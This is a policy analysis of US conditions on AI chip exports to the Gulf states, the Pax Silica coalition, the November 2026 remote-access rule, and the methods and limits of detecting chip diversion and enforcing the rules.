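G42's promise could not remove Chinese technology from the whole of the Emirates. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reported that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were still present there in May 2025. In February 2025, a source told Reuters of organised chip smuggling to China from several countries, including the Emirates.

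### The May 2025 deals and the first approvals

Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Emirates in May 2025, just after his administration announced the end of the Diffusion Rule. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump’s Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* notes that the rule would have capped chip sales to all three countries. Trump announced large chip deals on the trip but gave few details, and Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* suggested that officials might not yet have decided some crucial terms.

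The investment pledges are easier to find than the security terms. The Emirates promised matching investments in US AI infrastructure and reaffirmed the promise in 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Qatar agreed to an economic partnership that the Commerce Department values at $1.2 trillion or more, including direct investment in the United States. That is several times Qatar's annual economic output, so the figure must cover many years or rest on a very broad definition of partnership.

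The first large approvals came six months later, in November 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain, a company backed by the Saudi government, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Each allowance was worth about $1 billion, though prices vary, according to Business Recorder. Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. The approval covered only about 6% of these, which gave Humain a strong reason to stay on good terms with BIS. Humain also planned data centres with Musk's xAI, including one of 500 megawatts.

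Both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which Commerce did not publish. The department said that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", so some details may still have been under discussion. Bloomberg's Hawkins reported in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that people familiar with the approvals would not describe the conditions either.

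The Emirati ambassador called the approval a sign of confidence between the two governments and listed his country's investments in American data centres, energy, chip factories and minerals (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*).

### The Emirates' approved list

In July 2026 BIS stopped requiring licences for chips going to certain recipients in the Emirates. The rule, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took effect on 10 July. It keeps the licence requirement for the country as a whole but exempts three groups:

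- Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces
- G42 and its affiliate Core42
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify automatically. Other companies can apply to join, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS weighs American security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to comply with export rules and its record of complying.

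Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that chip access remains limited to approved entities. But for those entities, the rule is far less restrictive than the 2025 approvals. It does not cap the number of chips or require guards, KYC checks or reports on how recipients use the chips. The conditions on the 2025 approvals presumably still cover the chips G42 bought under those approvals. The May 2025 framework between the two governments may contain other conditions, but BIS did not include any of them in the rule.

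The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and the two companies must apply again if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then. The rule does not specify what becoming a U.S. company would involve. Moving their legal headquarters to Delaware would be a formality if the same Emirati shareholders stayed in control, but American owners and managers would bring the companies much more firmly under American law. The deadline at least gives BIS a date on which it can ask for more.

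Customers who rent G42's chips over the internet may not count as end users, because BIS used to hold that remote use was not an export. The remote-access rule of November 2026 partly closes this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule as an end-use control, and a place on the Emirati list does not override such controls. A supplier to G42 may therefore still need a licence because of G42's Chinese customers, but customers from countries not under an arms embargo would not trigger that requirement.

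Some of BIS's reasons for the new treatment concern export security. The Emirates have a system for controlling trade in sensitive goods, and a BIS export control officer in the country works with local authorities. Other reasons have little to do with whether chips will be safe there. BIS cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the Emirates' help during Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, noted that the Emirates are the only member of their new country group outside the multilateral export control regimes. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group.

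The rule also caused a dispute because BIS said in it that it would "favorably review" licence applications for chips and servers involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company linked to Trump's family, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and called for Lutnick to testify about it. The connection does not prove that the investment influenced BIS, but BIS gave no reason for singling out MGX, so outsiders cannot tell whether the firm earned this treatment through good security.

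### The agreement with Qatar

Qatar received its own agreement on 23 November 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) reports that officials agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. Around the same time, the two governments signed an agreement and a memorandum on AI, critical minerals and rare earths at their annual strategic dialogue in Washington, according to The Peninsula's *Qatar, US sign agreement and MOU to expand cooperation in AI* (2026).

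Commerce did not publish the text of the security requirements, but it said they cover physical access, remote access and KYC checks. BIS will monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis". The requirements address the main ways chips could reach a barred user, but how well they deal with each depends on the details. A KYC rule, for example, could require a data centre to trace a customer's owners through several shell companies, or only to ask for a registration certificate.

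Several other terms are missing from the announcement:

- which chips Qatar may buy, and where they will be
- which American companies will operate the 200,000 chips
- whether QAI may rent its chips to foreign customers
- how often BIS or an outside auditor will inspect
- what penalties Qatar or QAI would face for a breach

The type of chip matters because the Qatari limit is set in chips rather than computing power. The 2025 approvals used the GB300 as a common unit, so a company buying a chip twice as powerful could have only half as many. If the Qatari limit has no such unit, the computing power it allows will rise as chips improve. If chips in 2028 are twice as powerful as the GB300, for example, 300,000 of them would equal 600,000 GB300s.

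The announced value suggests that the agreement covers something more expensive than the chips of 2025. At that year's estimated price of about $29,000 each, 300,000 chips would cost $8.6 billion. Commerce put the value at "tens of billions of dollars", which implies at least $67,000 per chip. Newer chips may cost more, or the figure may include servers and networking equipment.

Press reports, including Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026), compared Qatar's 300,000 chips with the 35,000 approved in 2025 for each of Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. The comparison holds for Saudi Arabia but is out of date for the Emirates, whose approved recipients have had no published limit since July. Morningstar also reported that Nvidia's partners plan to use more than 200,000 Nvidia chips in Israel by 2030.

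Qatar's agreement gives Washington more leverage than the Emirati list does. Commerce has "agreed to authorize" the exports, which suggests that approvals will follow over the next two years, and BIS could withhold them if Qatar broke the rules. American companies will also operate two thirds of the chips. These companies have staff and assets in the United States, so prosecutors and courts there can reach them much more easily than they can reach QAI.

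### The three countries compared

| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published limit | None for approved recipients since July 2026 | 35,000 GB300 equivalents, for Humain | 300,000 chips through 2028 |
| Who operates the chips? | Government agencies, G42, Core42, eight American companies | Humain | QAI (up to 100,000), American companies (up to 200,000) |
| Who may use them? | Approved end users, though cloud customers may not count as such | Not published | Customers who pass KYC checks, on unpublished terms |
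| Who checks? | BIS, which has an officer in the country, with local authorities | BIS | BIS |
| What happens on breach? | No specific penalty published, but BIS can end the approval | No specific penalty published, but BIS can revoke the licence | No specific penalty published, but BIS can withhold further approvals |

The last row is the least informative because the governments have published no scale of penalties. General export law applies in all three countries, but its harshest remedies are hard to use against a friendly state. If an audit found that QAI had rented chips to an unidentified customer, stopping all deliveries would be drastic and might also hurt Nvidia and the American operators. A published series of smaller steps, such as a fine, a pause in deliveries and then a cut in the allowance, would be more credible because it would be easier to carry out.

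Governments have good reasons to keep some terms secret, because details such as where guards are posted and which networks connect to the machines would help a thief. But they could publish the KYC standard, the frequency of audits and the penalties without helping anyone break in. Keeping those terms secret mainly prevents Congress and the public from judging whether "rigorous" is a fair description. It may also help American negotiators, since the Saudi government cannot easily demand the terms Qatar received if it does not know what they are.

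None of the published terms concerns safety. Commerce has not announced any requirement for Humain, G42 or QAI to test the models they run, keep safeguards switched on or report incidents. The published terms also do not bar them from running Chinese open-weight models on the American chips, which Ball wanted the full-stack package to prevent. An American developer that operates its own models in Qatar would presumably use its usual safeguards, but QAI could choose its own safeguards.

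### Do the deals bind the Gulf to American rules?

Supporters of the deals can point to concessions the buyers have already made. G42 agreed to drop its Chinese partners, and the Emirates have developed export controls with the United States. All three countries will need new chips every few years. If they keep buying from American companies, Washington can keep asking for good behaviour, and American cloud companies in the Gulf can see much of what happens in their own data centres. Refusing all sales would give up this influence. The Trump administration has also argued that blanket restrictions may push allies and emerging markets towards Chinese suppliers.

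That last argument is hard to reconcile with the one about leverage. Strict terms might lose the sale if Chinese firms can supply enough good chips, but in that case the threat to withhold American chips is also weaker. The Lawfare article took the view that Chinese firms could not supply enough, which left the Gulf states with no alternative and Washington able to set strict terms. On that view, the United States was in a strong position in 2025 and had little reason to settle for mild conditions.

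Critics worry about where the computing power will be. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) treated the 2025 deals as a major spread of AI capabilities beyond the United States and China, and noted that advanced chips were the only ingredient of AI on which the United States still had a monopoly. Training data and algorithms are available in many places, so a government that obtains enough chips can hope to build powerful models of its own. It could then use them in ways Washington would dislike, even if no chips were smuggled to China.

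This risk differs from diversion, and the published conditions address it less well. Inventories and guards can show that the chips are still in the building, but not whether a security ministry is using them to sift through its citizens' messages. The Emirati armed forces can now receive advanced chips without a licence, and the rule does not require any check on what they train on them. General US restrictions on certain end uses, such as weapons of mass destruction, still apply.

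The Gulf data centres also face risks from war that no contract can remove. They are within range of Iranian missiles, and a host government could take control of the machines on its soil in a crisis.

*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) says that the July rule significantly relaxed controls on the Emirates and that it was unclear what the United States had received in return. BIS would answer that the United States received help against Iran, a renewed promise of investment and a commitment to prevent diversion. Only the last is a security condition on the chips, and BIS has not published how it will measure compliance.

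The case for the deals is strongest where an American company operates the data centre, as it does for most of Qatar's allowance. The operator is subject to American law, can close accounts and usually wants to protect its reputation with other governments. The case is weaker for a state company such as QAI, which has a financial reason to keep its access to chips but ultimately answers to its own government. It is weakest for the Emirati agencies, because officials have already granted them access without a published limit or expiry date, and withdrawing it would mean a public dispute with a military partner.

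Events since 2024 also show that conditions can loosen as relations improve. G42 first had to break with its Chinese partners to work with Microsoft. It then received a limited number of chips on unpublished terms, and eight months later it could import them without a licence. BIS gave largely military and commercial reasons for this, though G42 may have earned it by behaving well. From those reasons, other buyers could reasonably conclude that support in a war or a large investment can count for as much as a good audit.

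### Pax Silica

The State Department has tried to organise partners more broadly through Pax Silica, a coalition on the supply chains behind AI. It covers minerals, energy, factories, data centres and logistics as well as chips. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads it. Carnegie Endowment (2026), writing about India's accession, noted that some observers saw the coalition as a "club" whose members could control chokepoints in the semiconductor supply chain, while the State Department always presented it as more about AI than semiconductors.

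The United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom founded Pax Silica on 12 December 2025. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates became the eighth and ninth signatories, according to the Hudson Institute, a think tank. Nine new parties joined at a summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The European Commission signed for the European Union on the same day (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

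Reports of Pax Silica's membership differ because some outlets mistakenly counted the countries that signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the technology think tank ITIF, counted 25 signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration by August 2026, and 35 countries that had signed the separate statement. Canada and Mexico have not joined, which is odd for a coalition on American supply chains. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists their absence among the criticisms of the coalition.

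### What the signatories promised

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is a statement of intentions. Its signatories "believe", "encourage", "seek" and "endeavor", and the text has no deadlines, inspections or penalties. It does not name China, though passages on unfair dumping and "excessive dependencies" make the target fairly clear.

Two sentences of the Pax Silica declaration are relevant to export conditions. The signatories promise to try to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology, without defining who is trusted or what a partner must do to stay so. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technology. The word "respective" leaves each government with its own export controls, so Japan or Singapore could sign without agreeing to stop any shipment that its own law allows.

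On safety, the signatories recognise that "trustworthy systems" are essential to their security and prosperity. They do not define "trustworthy" or promise to test any model.

The second document, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, dates from the June summit. Its signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation that promotes investment and lets companies test and deploy "secure and trusted" AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The statement's wording is softer, and a government could argue that incident reporting or independent testing helps innovation by making customers trust the product. Still, the statement gives American diplomats a text to cite against rules they consider burdensome and offers little support for stricter safety rules.

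The signatories also plan to "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack". The Exports programme's exception for foreign national champions covers only packages for their home countries, so joint exports to other countries might need different rules.

Membership in Pax Silica does not appear to give a country any right to chips. The Emirates joined, but they received licence-free access through a BIS rule that cites their military partnership and the 2025 bilateral framework. Commerce did not mention the coalition when it announced Qatar's allowance. Bean describes a hub-and-spoke arrangement in which the United States combines the common declaration with separate agreements that suit each partner. These agreements contain the quantities and the security terms.

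### The August 2026 trade scheme

One Pax Silica project would tie a practical benefit to a check. On 12 August 2026 the State Department announced that it was seeking up to $50 million for a system to track AI-related goods, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*. The money would come from the Pax Silica Fund, which the department launched in March. The project would start with a trial in Panama and expand to other countries if the trial succeeds.

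The U.S. Department of State's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project*, the notice inviting American organisations to apply, describes a planned system for screening cargo. Shippers would submit data about their cargo, which an AI system would check for anomalies. Software would also compare inspectors' X-ray images and photographs with the declared contents, and should flag, for example, a crate declared as cooling pumps that has the density of servers. Shippers that pass would enter a register of trusted parties and could use a "Fast Lane" through customs in participating countries. A cryptographically signed log would record who handled the goods on the way.

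Such a log could help against diversion, because a smuggler would find it harder to relabel servers in a transit port if customs officers could compare the crate with its original record. But the notice describes a log that runs from a freight facility to the destination port, so it would not show whether a buyer later moved the chips to another building or who was using them over the internet. The notice mentions linking the system to "end-use deployment" but does not specify what a data centre operator would have to report.

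The scheme is voluntary, and shippers that join clear customs faster. Joining makes sense for an honest company, which loses money while its goods wait in port. Smugglers can stay out, so the scheme will catch few of them unless customs officers use the time they save to inspect other shipments more carefully. The timetable was ambitious. Applications closed on 20 August, eight days after the announcement, and the department expected work to begin on 30 September and take about two years.

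At the June summit, the Emirates proposed a platform to verify the location, control and authorised use of advanced American AI chips, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026) records that G42, Core42 and MGX were in the Emirati delegation. These companies have an interest in the idea, since a buyer that can prove where its chips are has a better case for getting more. The platform's value to everyone else would depend on who runs it and whether American inspectors could compare its records with the machines on site.

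## Checking and enforcing the conditions

A condition on an export changes behaviour only if someone is likely to notice a breach and can punish it. Suppose a buyer can earn $3 million by diverting chips worth $10 million. A civil fine under US export law can reach twice the value of the transaction, which is $20 million here. If officials catch one such buyer in twenty, the expected fine is $1 million, so diversion is still profitable. The expected fine exceeds the gain only if the chance of detection is above 15%. A shell company with no assets can't pay a fine, so officials have to threaten the people behind it with prison or its suppliers with penalties.

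Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent American chips in a third country, because BIS did not treat remote use as an export.

### The remote-access rule

BIS closed much of that gap with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. According to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS still has to interpret and enforce the new rule.

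The main control applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The control also covers foreign-made servers that contain the chips, however small the US share of their value.

Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), either at one data centre or across linked ones that share work as a single whole. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, the calculation is:

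989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At $25,000 each, 760 H100s cost about $19 million. A newer chip with four times the performance would reach the threshold at 190.

At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in three months. They would need a little over a year to reach 10²⁵, the training compute above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. The 760-H100 threshold therefore leaves a Chinese company enough computing power to adapt existing models and serve a modest number of customers, but too little to train a leading model quickly. The company might get more by renting from several unconnected data centres. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding sites together to be important subjects for comment.

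BIS will review these applications case by case, which is milder than its policy on sales. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even outside the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed this in May. In January, the licensing policy for these sales was a presumption of denial (Federal Register, 2026). A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary may therefore still be able to rent 1,000 chips that it has almost no chance of buying.

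The remote-access control exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products for an online shopper or posts for a social media user. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. But Alibaba and ByteDance run recommender systems and also develop large language models, and the same chips can do both jobs. A data centre would have to learn something about its customer's computations to verify that the exemption applies, and cloud providers can't easily see those computations.

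### Five countries and the customer checks

The rule's other licence requirement covers advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gives no country-by-country evidence for this. Without that evidence, the Brazilian government can't tell what it would have to improve to get off the list.

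The exemption for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent depends on reports from the exporter, which Stan says are monthly. The exemption does not cover the worldwide control on remote access. An American cloud company in Jakarta could import its chips under the exemption, but its supplier would need a licence if the supplier knew that 1,000 H100s were for a Chinese developer.

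Chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must also carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who indirectly owns them, which makes know-your-customer (KYC) checks part of complying with export law. Data centres that already supplied significant computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop. Those that do neither "face future export restrictions".

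BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. It has not explained how it would distinguish a country that tolerates evasion from one that misses much of it because it has few inspectors. The threat may still persuade host governments to inspect data centres themselves.

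### A Malaysian data centre gains a Chinese customer

Suppose a Malaysian company buys 4,000 H100 chips for a data centre in Johor, the state next to Singapore, and at first serves only local banks and hospitals. A year later, a software company registered in Singapore asks to rent some of the chips. The data centre's know-your-customer (KYC) check finds that the software company's ultimate parent is in Hangzhou, China.

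| Event | Power supplied to Chinese-owned customers | Does the rule require a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| The data centre buys 4,000 chips | None | Yes, because Malaysia is one of the five countries |
| The new customer rents 500 chips | 7.9m TPP | No new licence |
| The customer expands to 1,000 chips | 15.8m TPP | Yes, and the data centre must obtain it |
| The customer uses all 1,000 only for a recommender system | 15.8m TPP | No, because of the exemption |

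When the customer expands, the data centre must get a licence, although it is a foreign company and the chips have not moved. The American seller has not broken the rule if it did not know of such a customer when it made the sale. But if it learns of the arrangement and ships more chips for the same use, it needs a licence too. BIS could also have attached stricter terms to the first licence, such as requiring its approval for any Chinese-owned customer.

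If the data centre goes ahead without a licence, counting its chips will not reveal the breach. Only its customer records or a tip from an employee would. BIS could then fine the company or cut it off from American technology, but the 4,000 chips would stay in Johor.

A real case in the same state was more complicated. In *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, Tan (2026) cited a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. Speedmatrix is a subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. A landlord that checked only its direct tenant would have found a Malaysian firm with a parent in Singapore, not Alibaba.

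It is disputed whether such arrangements were already illegal. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

On 23 November, BIS filed a rule adding Speedmatrix and six other entities in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand to its Entity List (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). Exporters need a licence to send American technology to anyone on this list, and BIS often refuses to grant one. The next day, the Malaysian government said it would advise every data centre operator not to host, lease space to or serve the seven (CNA, 2026, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*). The advice is not binding, but operators that depend on American chips have good reason to follow it.

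Malaysia has a lot to lose from the new restrictions. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and that its trade minister said operators should comply. Even before BIS published the rule, bankers told Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, that about half of financing deals for planned data centres had stalled. Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, thought the projects most at risk were those that counted on Chinese demand. Some of the stalled projects presumably had no connection with Megaspeed or China, so enforcement is also hurting honest operators.

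### What each kind of check can show

Diverted chips have left the place where they should be, while rented chips are still there. An inspector therefore needs different evidence for each.

| Check | What it can show | What it misses | Cost and objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to BIS | Who received the chips and where they should be | False or careless statements | Cheap, but reveals business relationships |
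| Site visits | Whether the chips are there that day | Remote users, and moves between visits | Needs trained staff and the host's consent |
| Audits of customer records | Who rents the chips and who owns the customers | Hidden owners and falsified records | Expensive, and exposes confidential information |
| Location verification | Whether a chip is roughly where it should be | Who uses it, and for what | Cheap on recent chips, but buyers fear surveillance |

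On its own, a report mainly makes it easier to prosecute a later lie. Reports are most useful when officials can compare them with other information. For example, if an exporter reports 4,000 chips for a site with only enough electricity to run 1,000, officials have a reason to visit.

A site visit doesn't have to cover every chip. Suppose a data centre should hold 10,000 chips but 500 are missing. An inspector who picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see each chip will find at least one missing with a probability of:

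1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If only 50 chips are missing, the chance falls to about 26%. Sampling is therefore good at finding large-scale diversion but rather poor at finding small thefts. It also depends on the inspector choosing the chips and confirming that they are genuine and working. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over the diversion of servers to China, and alleged that dummy equipment had helped deceive auditors. The company was not a defendant.

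An audit of customer records is the only check in the table aimed at remote use. The auditor compares contracts, payments, ownership papers and usage logs. A customer may object that its logs reveal its research, and a hospital may object that its records contain patients' data. Auditors can avoid much of this problem by checking only how many chips each customer used and for how long, without opening the data. But they can't tell from those figures whether a Chinese customer trained a language model or a recommender system.

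### Location verification

Location verification relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends a short message to a chip, which signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of two milliseconds means that the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. Johor is about 2,600 kilometres from the Chinese city of Shenzhen, so a round trip between them would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre.

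A fast, genuine reply shows that the chip is near, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply is inconclusive, because it may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network.

*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal on the policy site rebuilding.tech, says the method can locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of miles. That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China but may not be enough to tell Johor from Singapore. According to rebuilding.tech, leading AI chips can already support the method with their existing functions, and the messages carry no private information. A smuggler can take a chip offline, but the missing replies would alert officials. Forging replies for thousands of chips would be much harder and might be feasible only for someone with a state's resources and physical access to the chips.

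The method would not have caught the arrangement in Johor, where the chips were in Malaysia and the user was Chinese. A missing response is also ambiguous, because chips fail, data centres close for repairs, and a military or intelligence customer may forbid outside connections. Someone has to follow up every chip that does not respond, so the method still needs inspectors, though it directs them to the right sites.

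Nvidia argued in August 2025 that kill switches and back doors in its chips would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit. This is a good argument against a function that lets an outsider disable a chip, but a weaker one against a signed reply that reveals only the chip's approximate location. Buyers may still not trust that a chip reports only its location. That July, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors after American lawmakers called for location tracking.

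Those lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act in both houses of Congress in May 2025. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on controlled chips. It also required exporters to tell BIS if they learned that someone had moved a chip without permission or tampered with it. BIS's summary of its November 2026 rule mentions customer checks and reports but not location verification.

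Nvidia has since adopted some of these measures itself. On 30 November 2026 it announced an expanded compliance programme to improve oversight of how customers buy, install and access its technology. The announcement came the week its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify before Congress (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). The company is creating posts for a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a vice president for intelligence and national security, all reporting to the chief executive (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*).

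The programme also requires overseas clients to use chip-tracking tools, according to Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Nvidia Unveils New Security, Export Control Measures* (2026). AiSeek's *NVIDIA Expands National Security and Export Control Compliance Plan* (2026) describes a narrower requirement for new cloud providers outside the United States, along with site checks after shipment. If AiSeek is right, existing customers could continue without the tools. Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, runs on more than 100,000 chips. That is a reasonable start, but Qatar alone may receive up to 300,000 chips by 2028.

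Nvidia knows its customers and products far better than BIS does, and can withhold parts and support from a suspicious buyer. But it earns money from every sale and wrote the programme's rules. The programme would be more convincing if BIS or an outside auditor could see which customers had failed Nvidia's checks and what the company did about them.

### How many chips are diverted?

Nobody has a reliable count of diverted chips. Researchers can add up known cases, which misses undiscovered deals, or subtract the number of chips they can locate from the number companies sold, which wrongly counts chips in warehouses as missing.

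CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The estimate relied on indirect evidence, such as press reports of individual deals. It can support the claim that smuggling is serious, but the range is too wide to show whether smuggling rose or fell after a rule change.

The Megaspeed case suggests that the number of chips smuggled into China could be large. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. A headline in The Information put Nvidia chip sales to China through ties with a former Megaspeed executive at more than $7 billion. At $25,000 a chip, that would be about 280,000 chips, twice the CNAS middle estimate for 2024.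 But the sales may cover several years and include whole servers. They may also include chips that stayed in a third country for Chinese customers, which CNAS would not have counted as smuggled into China.

### Prosecutions, fines and staff

The Justice Department announced one of its first large chip-smuggling cases, Operation Gatekeeper, in December 2025. A Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty, and the network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At $25,000 each, that is about 6,400 chips, or less than 5% of the CNAS middle estimate for a single year. In the much larger Super Micro case, prosecutors alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers under the scheme, and that many of them went on to China.

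The biggest fines have gone to established companies. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million, roughly twice the value of the goods involved, over exports to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Such a fine gives other large companies a strong reason to check their customers, since they have assets to lose and want to keep exporting. It does much less to deter a small trading firm that can close after one delivery.

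Penalties are rising and pending legislation could increase them further, but the government has slowed its training and outreach for exporters, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026). The slowdown comes at a bad time, since the November rule gives duties to foreign data centres that may never have applied for an American licence. Some will break the rule because they don't understand it, which will leave investigators less time for deliberate breaches.

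BIS is a small agency for this work. Its budget was $191 million in fiscal year 2025, and Congress raised it to about $235 million for 2026. Megaspeed's reported deals with Nvidia were worth around fifty times as much. CNAS noted in 2025 that BIS had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, which contains four of the five countries in the new rule. An officer who worked only on data centre visits, and spent a week on each including preparation and follow-up, could visit about 45 a year.

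More licences could weaken enforcement if enforcement staff also have to process them. BIS must now review sales to five more countries and decide case by case which Chinese companies may rent chips. Fees from exporters could pay for more staff, but training officers to read server inventories and trace shell companies takes time.

### Lighter rules for better verification

In a proposal on rebuilding.tech, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress suggests making export controls depend on how secure a chip is. BIS would restrict chips that are easy to smuggle or misuse, and relax the restrictions for chips with features that make smuggling easier to detect. Chip companies would then have a commercial reason to develop those features, because secure chips could be sold in more markets.

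Burga wrote the details for a licence exception in the AI Diffusion Rule that let companies in many countries each receive up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. In countries with a higher risk of smuggling, he would have cut the limit to 200 for chips without a "High Security" certificate and kept it at 1,700 for chips with one. A smuggling network that wanted 17,000 uncertified chips a year would then need 85 buyers instead of 10, which would make the operation harder to organise and more likely to be noticed.

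To earn the certificate, a chip company would have to show that BIS could regularly verify a chip's location, or that the chip would become much less useful for prohibited work, especially after it moved to a barred country. The features that do this would also have to resist or reveal tampering. The company would pay for the tests, report any successful bypass, and lose the certificate if the features stopped working. Burga would not use the scheme to send chips to China or Russia, whose governments have the resources to defeat such features.

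One possible precedent dates from 2016, when BIS exempted sensitive data from ordinary export rules if companies encrypted it to a high standard. The large American cloud providers now offer services that meet this standard. The comparison with chips is encouraging but imperfect, because properly encrypted data stays secret even from someone who holds a copy, while a smuggled chip can still be used unless it has a working lock.

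Exporters can reply that BIS's existing powers are enough. BIS can refuse a licence or make it conditional on inspections or location checks, put a company on the Entity List, and refer smugglers for prosecution. On this view, BIS needs more investigators rather than new technical requirements, which could delay products and put off honest buyers. Burga agrees that BIS has the legal powers it needs, because he thinks the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already lets it adopt his scheme. But he argues that an agency with so few staff needs chips that are easier to monitor, and companies have little reason to make them if secure and insecure chips face the same restrictions.

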